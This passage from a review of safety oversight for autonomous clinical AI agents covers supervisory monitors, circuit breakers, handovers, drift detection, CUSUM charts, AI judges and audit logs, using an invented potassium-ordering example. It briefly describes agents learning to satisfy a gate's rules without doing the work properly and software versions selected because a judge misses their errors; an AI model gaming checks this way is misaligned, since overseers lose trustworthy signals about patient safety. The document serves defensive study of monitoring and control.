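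UpDoc is building a heart-failure agent for the federal ADVOCATE program. ARPA-H says that rules written by clinicians will check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.

Atman Health, another company in the program, also separates conversation from decisions. Hodson (2026) reports that its language model talks to patients and interprets their records, while a fixed rules engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the treatment decisions. The engine checks for contraindications before it proposes a drug, but it still depends on the language model to read the record correctly. The engine is also hard to review, because a pharmacist can check the potassium limits in one sitting but not 9,000 criteria. Atman plans a shadow-mode study at one center before it applies for FDA authorization.

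### Supervisory monitors

A dose can pass every check in a gate and still be wrong for the patient. A supervisory monitor looks for such errors and for problems that build up over many orders. Stanford's version, also for ADVOCATE, will first pick out unusual cases, then apply written rules, and finally have an AI agent investigate in depth. Each stage will use more computing power than the one before, so the in-depth investigation is presumably reserved for doubtful cases.

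ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the monitor to assess the risk of acting and of not acting, then let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the acting agent's reasoning deteriorates, the monitor must stop the agent and put it into a safe mode. Developers must build and train the monitor independently of the acting agent, partly so that it does not learn to agree with that agent.

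The program's second-year targets are a serious error rate below 3% for the acting agent and at least 95% accuracy for most of the monitor's judgments. Suppose the agent and monitor only just meet these targets, and the monitor is equally accurate with sound and bad actions. Out of 1,000 actions, 30 would contain a serious error, and the monitor would catch 28 or 29 of them. It would also flag about 48 of the 970 sound actions, so more than 60% of its alarms would be false. The monitor would still prevent a lot of harm, but clinicians would spend most of their review time on sound actions.

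ARPA-H also wants the monitor to respond in under a second by then. An in-depth investigation would probably take longer, so the system would have to either hold doubtful actions or let them through and investigate afterwards. Holding a potassium tablet for several minutes does no harm.

A monitoring system can fail along with the software it monitors. If both depend on the same laboratory feed and the feed stops, no alerts arrive and nothing appears to be wrong. Liu and Liu recommend a heartbeat check (a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm) and a backup message route that does not run on the failed system.

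### ClinGuard's circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker withdraws an AI system's permission to act before anyone has found the fault, much as a household breaker cuts the power. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the paperwork of moving patients between services, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility.

ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy: shadow mode, approval of every action, and independent action. Near misses, delays or worse performance for one group of patients can all lower the level automatically. The level can also drop if the gate approves everything, since the software may have learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work properly. An overdue task or a cluster of refusals should trip the circuit breaker within seconds, which can halt an action already under way. Slower trends affect only later actions. The statistics behind these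 triggers belong with drift monitoring.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate by inserting five kinds of fault, including out-of-date patient data and invented policy numbers. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in computer-generated records and 87.4% of 500 in records derived from real patients. The checks added about 0.1 seconds to a process that took around 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The breaker acted in less than a thousandth of a second.

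These results are stronger evidence that the gate blocks faults than that it operates safely. The team derived the faults from the gate's own rules, which made them easier for the gate to catch. No transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so it isn't yet known how well the gate lets valid transactions through. The breaker has never been used in live patient care. ClinGuard also allows independent action only for low-risk administrative tasks, so a doctor would still have to sign the potassium order.

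### When acceptable steps add up to harm

Liu and Liu describe a traveler on warfarin whose AI agent postpones a blood test and then closes the task that held the only reminder. A gate that checked the agent's steps one at a time could easily pass them all, because a protocol allows the short delay. But the test is still due, and nobody is responsible for it. The patient may then start a medicine that interacts with warfarin, and the old result will still look reassuring.

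Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to put things right the recovery margin. It has three parts:

- **Biological reserve** is whether the patient's body can still be brought back to safety. Bleeding or a worsening test result suggests that time is short.
- **Operational reserve** is whether staff can reach the patient, do the test and act on it in time.
- **Epistemic reserve** is whether anyone has recent, reliable information with which to recognize the problem.

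A good value for one part should not offset a dangerous gap in another. For example, a traveler may feel well and live near a clinic, but without a current test result nobody knows whether the dose is safe.

An action can be recoverable without being reversible. Nobody can take back a potassium tablet once the patient has swallowed it, but the situation is recoverable if a nurse checks the patient's potassium level the next day. Closing a reminder is easy to reverse, but it can do more damage because staff may not realize they need to reopen it.

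To keep such tasks from getting lost, Liu and Liu propose an obligation ledger, a list of unfinished tasks with a deadline and a responsible person for each. In the warfarin case, the entry would stay open until a clinician had reviewed a test result from the right patient and arranged any follow-up. Replacing the AI model would not clear the list. A task could pass to someone else only if that person accepted it, and its entry would stay open after the transfer.

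The other main proposal is to narrow the agent's permissions automatically while there is still time to correct the problem. If the traveler's test deadline is close and no test is confirmed, a monitor outside the agent would stop it from postponing the test again or changing the dose. The agent could still contact the patient and track the test. The block would not interrupt the patient's warfarin, because stopping it could cause a clot.

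In the potassium system, each dose requires a repeat test within 24 hours. The hospital could set a warning at 20 hours, which leaves time to take blood and get a result. If three patients on one ward triggered the warning on the same day, the monitor could suspend automatic orders there, because the ward evidently could not keep up with the tests.

Some evidence suggests that task completion is a poor measure of safety. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, in which AI agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored only 32% to 88% for the quality of their triage. No trial has tested the recovery margin or automatic narrowing with patients. Liu and Liu say that their approach must be compared with ordinary safeguards and could create extra work or too many escalations. They also expect it to add little for short tasks that end with a clinician's review.

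### Handing over to a named person

Liu and Liu describe four permission states: the software acts, acts within tighter limits, only recommends, or leaves everything to staff. The hospital has to decide in advance which of these applies after each kind of failure, and who takes over. These are possible rules for the invented potassium system:

| Event | Fallback state | Who must take over | Time to accept | If nobody accepts |
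|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium above 5.3 | No more orders for this patient | Ward doctor, by phone | 10 minutes | Senior doctor on call |
| Repeat test late | No more orders for this patient | Ward doctor, by message | 1 hour | On-call doctor, by phone |
| Four inappropriate orders in a day | No orders on any ward; doctors get ordinary alerts | Medication safety pharmacist | 30 minutes | Medical director |
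| Gate or laboratory feed fails | No orders on any ward; laboratory phones urgent results | Duty manager | 15 minutes | Medical director |

Physiological devices often need a preset dose to fall back on. The potassium software can simply stop ordering, but somebody still has to deal with the doses it has already ordered.

In Liu and Liu's proposal, a handover is complete when the receiving clinician can reconstruct what has happened and accepts responsibility for what remains. Clicking "acknowledge" shows only that the message arrived. If a repeat potassium test is late, the doctor would need to see the original result of 3.2, when the nurse gave the 24 mmol, the latest kidney test, when the repeat was due, and why the software has stopped. The doctor would then enter a plan under their own name, such as "blood test at 2 p.m., I will check the result." Until then, the previous service keeps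 responsibility and the system calls the backup. If the patient is deteriorating, the emergency team comes immediately, without waiting for the handover.

Liu and Liu propose testing warm takeovers, in which the clinician has already been involved from time to time, and cold ones, in which the case is new to them. Most takeovers on a night shift would be cold. The tests would also compare clinicians who had only the patient's record with others who had the agent's raw history or a structured summary. A hospital could run this comparison in a simulation before relying on any of these sources.

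### Alarm overload and loss of skill

Handing control back depends on staff noticing the alert, and hospitals already produce far too many alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in 31 days in intensive care units with a total of 77 beds. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms reviewed, 88.8% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital took longer to respond when they had recently had more alarms that needed no action. The study could not prove that the alarms caused the delay, but the pattern is what one would expect if frequent alarms tire staff.

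AI can easily add to clinicians' workload. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that triages blood pressure and other readings sent from patients' homes. It takes about 94.5 seconds and costs 34 cents per reading, and it tends to raise an alarm when a case is uncertain. In a retrospective comparison, it detected deterioration more reliably than individual clinicians, but the clinicians had worked from prepared summaries, while the agent could search the record. The benefit depends on clinicians having time to answer the extra alarms. If they don't, Liu and Liu would reduce what the AI may do or add staff rather than silence alarms that matter for safety.

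A slower problem is that staff may lose skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

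Pilots who rely on automation may lose some skills sooner than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hands-on flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display and recognizing instrument failures. Similarly, a doctor who has not ordered potassium for a year will probably still know the dose, and the greater worry is that they will no longer think to ask why a patient keeps losing it. No study cited here has measured whether this happens to doctors.

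### The danger of stopping

Switching off can carry its own risks. ClinGuard, for example, authorizes nothing if it cannot check its policies or write to its log. This protects patients from unchecked actions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital then depends on ClinGuard being available.

If the potassium system stops, doctors will again have to treat the 60 patients a day it would have handled. Roughly 15 to 60 other patients will already have had an order and be waiting for a repeat test, which is due 6 to 24 hours after each dose. The hospital therefore needs to stop new orders without deleting the tests, reminders and escalation calls for existing ones. It should keep a list of the waiting patients somewhere that staff can reach if the software is down.

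How cautious the system should be also depends on who is available to take over. Liu and Liu point out that restricting the AI may also harm patients who cannot get timely care from a clinician. A large hospital with a doctor on every ward can use a sensitive circuit breaker, but a small hospital at night may do better to suspend the AI on one ward at a time and call in extra help before suspending it on the rest.

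Staff can practice for a stoppage. The hospital could switch off the potassium system on one ward for a day each month, when extra staff are on duty, and doctors would handle the low results themselves. The record would have to show prominently that automatic orders were off, or doctors might assume the software had already dealt with the patient.

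## Detecting drift when the system changes its own outcomes

Stoppage drills help only if somebody notices that the system has gone wrong. Ward staff often miss drift because it develops slowly and each wrong order looks like an isolated mistake. The potassium system's safety case includes the claim that the hospital will notice when the evidence behind it stops being true. The hospital needs measurements to support that claim, but the system's own treatment can distort them.

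### How drift starts

Software can perform worse even when nobody at the hospital has changed it. These are possible causes for the potassium system, which is an invented example and not clinical advice.

| Kind of drift | Clinical cause | Effect on the potassium system |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift: the data change | A new laboratory analyzer | Results read 0.1 mmol/L too low, so patients with a true level of 3.5 get doses |
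| Concept drift: the same data mean something different | A changed guideline | Doctors start using a new drug that raises potassium, and the exclusion list does not contain it |
| Different patient mix | A new ward for older patients | More patients have kidneys that only just meet the limit |
| Workflow drift: staff collect or record data differently | Fewer rounds of blood collection | Repeat tests come late |
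| Silent model update | A supplier replaces the language model behind a product without changing its name | The agent starts to misread notes about swallowing |

Concept drift is especially hard to find in the incoming data, because the potassium results and kidney tests look the same as before. Some causes of input drift are also easy to overlook, such as new batches of reagent (the chemicals used in a test), which *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists alongside new analyzers. Silent updates are hard to trace afterwards. According to *From model failure to system harm*, records of software versions are incompletely linked to records of problems after release, so an investigator may not learn that an update came just before a fault.

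### Drift in systems already in use

In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* noted that most studies of drift had used research datasets rather than models running in live care. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) helps to fill that gap. It followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, while their models and thresholds stayed the same.

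Kopanitsa measured ranking and calibration. Ranking is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

| What the system predicts | Slope before release | First 6 months | Later | Ranking before release | First 6 months | Later |
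|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In the first six months, ranking barely moved in the deterioration and sepsis systems, but the slope fell by about 13%. A hospital that checked only ranking would have thought both systems were fine. The scan system's ranking, by contrast, started to fall early and ended 0.07 lower.

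Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' ages or other characteristics. This is useful because a hospital can see missing data immediately, while outcomes took one day to eight weeks to confirm. But these are associations at a single organization, so the missing data may not have caused the decline.

A model can underestimate risk when its data are old. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which proposes a standard record of every use of a medical model, describes intensive-care software that warns of circulatory failure. Among patients who were within eight hours of circulatory failure, the software's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last lactate test became older. A clinician could have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. The developers had looked for this effect before release but found only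 a small one, because their test excluded periods when lactate results were missing.

The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), used 27.8 million observations to examine a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Of the patients the score flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within that period, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. There were also about 18,000 more false alarms in 2020. Performance had not drifted significantly before the pandemic.

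Much of that decline occurred because the outcome became less common, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients, while the score kept flagging about the top tenth. If the score had detected the same share of true cases and raised false alarms at the same rate as before, the figure would still have dropped to about 15%. A hospital that blamed the model for the whole decline would overestimate how much the model had worsened.

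Input drift can also be real but harmless. In March 2023, Clalit Health Services in Israel switched to a new test kit for LDH, an enzyme in the blood. A few months later, its monitoring of a model that predicts hospitalization detected the change. *A global log for medical AI* estimates that after 18 months, the new kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients.

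These cases don't give a general rate of decline. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces a 91% figure to Vela and colleagues, who studied 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. It warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

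### Comparing old data with new

The simplest check compares incoming data with the data from testing. The population stability index (PSI) does this with one number. The hospital sorts the values into bands, finds the share in each band then and now, and adds up:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. The invented figures below show roughly what would happen if a new analyzer read potassium 0.1 mmol/L too low.

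| Potassium result (mmol/L) | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 7% | 11% | 0.018 |
| 3.5 to 3.9 | 30% | 34% | 0.005 |
| 4.0 to 4.4 | 41% | 39% | 0.001 |
| 4.5 or above | 22% | 16% | 0.019 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.043 |

The PSI is well below 0.1, so nobody would investigate. Yet the share of low results has risen by more than half, and the system's 60 eligible alerts a day would become roughly 90. A simple daily count of alerts would show this almost at once. The PSI treats changes across the whole range equally, but this system acts only near its limits, so the hospital should monitor that part of the range separately. Neither check would detect concept drift that leaves the results unchanged.

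A planned change of equipment allows a more direct test. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools recommends processing some slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the algorithm's outputs. When the potassium team runs the same blood samples on both analyzers, it could count how many patients would get a different order.

### Checking predictions and disagreement

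Calibration checks compare predicted risks with what happened, so they can find concept drift that input checks miss. They apply only to models that predict a risk, and they can't be run until the outcomes are known. They don't apply to the potassium rule, which predicts no risk, but they would apply to a trained model added to spot contaminated samples.

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose reviewing a model if its calibration slope moves by more than 20% or its ranking falls by more than 5%. None of Kopanitsa's four systems would have crossed either threshold in the first six months. Later, the deterioration and sepsis systems would have crossed the calibration threshold, the scan system only the ranking threshold, and the outpatient system neither. A hospital would have to adjust the thresholds to the harm that a wrong prediction could do.

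Hospitals often buy models whose inner workings they can't inspect. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a way to monitor one such model, which looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five independent models read the same scan, and if they disagree with the main model, the radiologist learns that its answer is doubtful. This check works immediately and doesn't need a confirmed diagnosis. It misses errors that all six models share, and Stanford HAI notes that poor images and flawed input data can also undermine a model. For example, a mislabelled blood tube would give six potassium models the same wrong data.

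Hospitals can also monitor how often people agree with the software. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this with chest X-rays at two NHS sites. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site. At the other it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, according to the statistical model. The readers might have learned when to trust the AI or might have stopped checking it. The study did not have a confirmed diagnosis for each X-ray, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

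### When treatment hides the answer

All of these checks become harder to interpret when the system's output leads to treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange an early appointment for patients at high risk.

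Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra help, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. Only 20 patients return, so the model appears to have been right about 20% of the patients it flagged instead of 40%. The model appears less accurate as the appointments prevent more returns. An error can also count as a correct prediction if the model wrongly clears a patient but the clinician arranges an appointment anyway and prevents the return.

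A harmful system can look accurate for the same reason. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment, the death appears to confirm the prediction. Feng and colleagues describe a milder version, in which emergency staff are more likely to readmit someone because a model labelled them high-risk.

This problem is worse for software that acts alone, because no clinician decides case by case whether to follow it. Suppose the potassium system gives 60 patients a dose and 45 have normal results the next day. The dose helped five of those 45 if the other 40 would have recovered without it, and 30 if only 15 would have, but the hospital's records would look the same in both cases.

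The success rate could rise as the system got worse. If nurses began taking more samples from arms with a running drip, more patients with normal potassium would get falsely low results. The software would give them doses they did not need. Their next samples, taken properly, would usually be normal, and the dashboard would count those patients as successes.

Retraining can turn the feedback effect into a lasting error. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Doctors may prescribe statins to people with high scores, and some of those patients avoid a heart attack as a result. A new model trained on their records would rate similar people as low risk, and doctors might stop offering them statins. Successfully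 treating high-risk patients can also lower a calibration slope, so a falling slope alone does not show that a model has got worse.

### The missing second opinion

When clinicians approve each action, their rejections give the hospital a running count of possible errors. The hospital loses that count when the AI acts without approval. In radiology, it also loses the audits that compare radiologists' readings. To replace them, Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. They expect incident reports to be too rare to be enough.

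Losing the count of rejections may matter less than losing independent readings. Kopanitsa had data on how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts from two of the systems, and found only a weak link with declining calibration. An independent reading is more useful because the reader forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer. Hospitals should therefore hide that answer from auditors where they can. For a potassium order, the auditor could see the record as it stood before the dose, decide what to order, and only then learn what the software did.

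### Random review, withheld doses and causal adjustment

In random review, reviewers judge whether sampled orders were appropriate given what staff could have known at the time, so they don't need the missing outcome. They should not see the repeat test, because a normal result would make almost any dose look sensible. No patient loses treatment, so the ethical concerns are minor, but nobody checks the orders outside the sample. Review can't show whether appropriate orders help patients, and it may miss errors caused by facts absent from the record.

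To learn what happens without the software, a hospital can randomly withhold the software's action from some patients, called a hold-out set. The potassium system could withhold 5% of its orders, or three a day, and send a doctor an ordinary alert instead. After about ten weeks, the hold-out set would have roughly 200 patients, which is usually enough to show whether the software raises the share of patients whose potassium returns to normal within a day from 50% to 60%. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that patients whom doctors happened to leave untreated are not a substitute for a hold-out set.

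Withholding has a real ethical cost, because some patients go without a tool that their doctors think would help them. Chislett and colleagues nevertheless argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary for prediction models, since without them the model may become inaccurate for everybody. They compare three ways of choosing the patients:

| Method | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without individual consent | Represents all patients | Individuals lose a possible benefit without agreeing to it |
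| Random hospitals or areas | Doctors can treat all their patients alike | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the chosen places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Respects each patient's choice | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the results may mislead |

Asking for consent protects patients but weakens the evidence, and no method avoids this conflict. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* finds withholding more acceptable when the condition is not life-threatening and ordinary care already works well. Mildly low potassium mostly fits that description, and patients in the holdout group would still get a doctor's attention. The alert must clearly state that the software has not ordered anything. Withholding an alert for sepsis would be much harder to defend.

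Causal adjustment uses statistics to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. It doesn't require withholding treatment from any patient, but it depends on assumptions that the hospital can't fully test. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a monitoring chart can ignore the effect of treatment on the data if either the record contains everything that influenced who got treated or any bias in who got treated stays constant over time. The method is less likely to detect drift when clinicians treat the patients for whom the model has become unreliable.

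Causal adjustment also requires similar patients who did and did not get the treatment. With a risk score, both groups exist because clinicians make different decisions about similar patients. But the potassium system treats everyone who meets its limits, so there would be almost no untreated patients to compare unless the hospital withheld some doses. A fully automatic system may therefore need randomization more than an advisory one does.

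Other methods test for the feedback effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervening on a limited number of cases to find out whether a model's predictions change outcomes, and repeating the test as conditions change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which tries to separate drift that the model caused from drift with outside causes. Either method could warn the potassium team that its outcome data have become unreliable, but the team would still need random review to count inappropriate orders.

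### A CUSUM chart for inappropriate orders

The potassium team reviews six random orders a day, so most days it finds nothing wrong. One inappropriate order means little, but several close together may mean the rate has risen. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up this evidence.

The chart compares the accepted rate of inappropriate orders, 1%, with the unacceptable rate, 3%. An inappropriate order is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so it adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or 1.10, to the score. An appropriate order is slightly less likely at 3%, so it adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99), or −0.020. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of appropriate orders cannot offset later inappropriate ones. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

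This is one possible run:

| Reviews | Finding | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All correct | 0 |
| 21 | Inappropriate | 1.10 |
| 22–50 | All correct | 0.52 |
| 51 | Inappropriate | 1.62 |
| 52–70 | All correct | 1.24 |
| 71 | Inappropriate | 2.34 |
| 72–81 | All correct | 2.14 |
| 82 | Inappropriate | 3.24 |
| 83–94 | All correct | 3.00 |
| 95 | Inappropriate | 4.10: alarm |

The standard approximation for the average number of reviews before an alarm uses the average change in score per review. At a true rate of 3%, that change is 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.020, or about +0.013. With the alarm at *h* = 4:

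Average reviews to detect 3% ≈ (*h* + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.013 ≈ 230

At the accepted rate the score falls by about 0.0092 per review, and only an unlucky run of errors can set off the alarm:

Average reviews between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.0092 ≈ 5,400

The results below are approximate. The formulas don't account for how far the last error carries the score past 4, so the true intervals are somewhat longer.

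| Orders reviewed each day | Average time to detect a 3% rate | Inappropriate orders in that time | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 days | About 68 | About 2.5 years |
| 60 | 4 days | About 7 | About 3 months |

At the accepted rate, the system would place about 23 inappropriate orders in 38 days, so the slower chart allows about 45 more than the hospital agreed to accept. Most would probably do little harm because the dose is small, but the hospital has to decide whether that delay is tolerable before it reduces review to 10%. It could also review every order for a week or two after any known change, such as a new analyzer.

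The chart detects larger failures sooner. If half the orders became inappropriate, it would usually raise an alarm within two days. The earlier rule of suspending the software after four inappropriate orders in a day would hardly help at this stage, because reviewers see only six orders.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every inappropriate order. If they recognize only half, a true rate of 3% looks like 1.5%, and the average delay, by the same approximation, is about 1,300 reviews, or seven months. Having a second person check some of the orders that the first reviewer passed would help reveal the missed ones.

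The hospital must also keep the data long enough to investigate. Luis and colleagues lost part of the monitoring data from one site because the platform deleted it after 30 days. With the same 30-day limit and an average delay of 38 days, the potassium team could find the record of the first errors already deleted.

### Small groups of patients

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. *A global log for medical AI* describes a model at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York that predicts missed appointments. It predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of its predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the overall figures.

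Suppose patients over 80 receive ten of the potassium system's 60 daily orders, and the rate of inappropriate orders rises to 3% in that group alone. The overall rate would rise only to about 1.3%, which the main chart would take a very long time to detect. A separate chart for patients over 80 would get about one review a day, so it would take around 230 days to detect the increase.

Reviewing more orders from that group shortens the delay, and six a day would bring it back to about 38 days. The hospital should keep these extra reviews out of the main chart, or give them less weight, because they do not represent all patients.

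More charts also produce more false alarms. *A global log for medical AI* tracked the gap between the intensive care model's ranking of men and of women. The CUSUM briefly crossed its warning line, probably because some periods contained few patients. Feng and colleagues add that setting a separate standard for each group requires more data beforehand, which may delay the system's release. The potassium team would do best to choose a few groups in which it has reason to expect harm, such as patients whose kidney function is close to the limit.

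### Using AI to review AI

Reviewing all 60 orders would detect drift much sooner, but clinicians rarely have the time. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* notes that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. An AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria, could review every order.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects studies that found serious weaknesses in judges. Eight judge designs were good at finding false statements in clinical notes but little better than chance at detecting missing facts. In a test of a support system for pediatricians, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of note-writing software, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of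 suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

High agreement with clinicians does not rule out such failures when inappropriate orders are rare, so the hospital has to count how many of those orders the judge finds. This is slow because six random reviews a day would find only about 22 inappropriate orders a year at the accepted rate. The team can get an earlier answer by testing the judge on copies of real orders with a planted fault, such as a deleted note of heart disease.

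Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's model version, instructions and criteria before testing. After that, clinicians should keep reviewing a random sample of the cases the judge did not flag, without knowing its verdict. For the potassium system, clinicians would continue the six random reviews and also examine flagged orders. Only the random reviews should go into the CUSUM chart, because flagged orders contain more errors by design.

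The judge can drift too, so the team can regularly have it regrade the same set of old cases, which clinicians have already graded. If its grades change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while clinicians find more errors in new orders, the ordering software or the patients have probably changed in a way the judge can't detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart of disagreements between the judge and clinicians to show when to investigate.

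If developers use the judge's scores to choose between versions of the software, they will tend to select the version whose mistakes the judge fails to detect. The scores will then improve even if patient care does not. Clinicians who had no part in the selection should compare the new version with the old one on cases that the developers have never seen.

### What each alarm should trigger

An alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three levels: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate, and red to return to an earlier version. The potassium team would also need to decide what happens to automatic orders in the meantime. These possible rules are invented, like the rest of the example.

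| Alarm | First check | Automatic orders meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in daily alerts, or PSI above 0.1 | Laboratory's analyzers, reagents and sample quality | Continue, unless the laboratory confirms a fault |
| More missing data or late repeat tests | Data feed and blood collection on each ward | A doctor confirms each order on the affected wards |
| CUSUM chart reaches 4 | A second clinician rereads the errors and looks for a common cause | A doctor confirms each order on every ward |
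| Chart for one patient group reaches 4 | Extra reviews in that group | The execution gate excludes the group |
| Judge and clinicians disagree more often | The judge's grades on the fixed set of old cases | Continue, with more clinician reviews |
| One order causes serious harm | Full investigation | Stop everywhere |

With six reviews a day, a false CUSUM alarm comes only about once in two and a half years, so the hospital can respond strongly to every alarm. It could also connect the CUSUM chart to a circuit breaker. Switching off a judge needs more care. If it also blocks unsafe orders, switching it off may remove a safeguard, so the team should have a replacement ready.

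Sources disagree about when to retrain a model. Al-Horani and Tadesse list a PSI above 0.2 as a trigger, though their procedure includes human review first. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after the team has found the cause. Finding the cause first is safer. If an analyzer reads too low, the laboratory should fix the analyzer, because a model retrained on the low readings would become wrong again after the repair. Kolla and colleagues also found that rebuilding the veterans' score without the variables that had shifted most did not reduce its drift. If a system treats patients, retraining it on its own results could also add the feedback effect.

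If the team produces a new model, it has to decide separately whether the new model is good enough and whether the current one is still safe. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for making both decisions and simulates 11 rounds of updates to a sepsis model. In the last round, the new model detected 43% of cases, below the required 65%, and the procedure rejected it. In the same round, an alarm showed that the model already in use was no longer reliable. A hospital in that position has no version it can safely run, so its doctors would have to go back to working from ordinary alerts.

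## Recording actions so that they can be audited as they happen

When an alarm suggests that a system has gone wrong, the hospital has to find out which orders were wrong, why, and whether any of the affected patients still need help. Staff can do this quickly only if the software recorded the details of each order in the audit trail when it placed the order.

### Three meanings of "real-time audit"

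The phrase can refer to any of these activities. The potassium system is invented, and nothing about it is clinical advice.

| Activity | Timing | In the potassium system |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | As each event happens | The execution gate records the result, its checks and the order |
| Live alarms | Seconds or minutes later | Software detects a repeat result above 5.3 and phones the ward doctor |
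| Investigation | Minutes to months later | A pharmacist works out why the patient got the dose |

Writers on the subject use "real-time" and "audit" loosely. Al-Horani and Tadesse include a model's accuracy among the measures to track in real time, although a hospital can't calculate accuracy until it knows the patients' outcomes. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, use "auditing" for a continuing program of checks on bias, explanations, drift and legal compliance. A hospital that is offered "real-time audit" should ask what the product does, because software can log every order instantly without anyone noticing a dangerous one for weeks.

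### What staff need to know at once

Suppose the repeat test after an automatic dose comes back at 5.4. Within minutes, the ward doctor needs to know what the software ordered, for which patient, based on what data, and what has happened since. The pharmacist who may have to suspend the system also needs to know which version placed the order and who authorized it to act. Both need to know whether the same fault has affected other patients, so they must be able to search the log by ward, software version and the values the gate used.

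Other questions can wait for a monthly review, because answering them requires many records and no patient's treatment that day depends on the answers. These include whether the gate blocks too many sound orders, whether late repeat tests cluster on certain shifts, and whether anyone has opened log entries without a good reason.

### One order, from alert to review

This is the full audit record for the order that led to the result of 5.4.

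| Question | Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| To whom? | Patient | Hospital number 70418, ward 6, bed 12 |
| What prompted it? | Alert and test | Alert 2207; blood sample L3381, taken at 8:05 a.m., result released at 9:12 |
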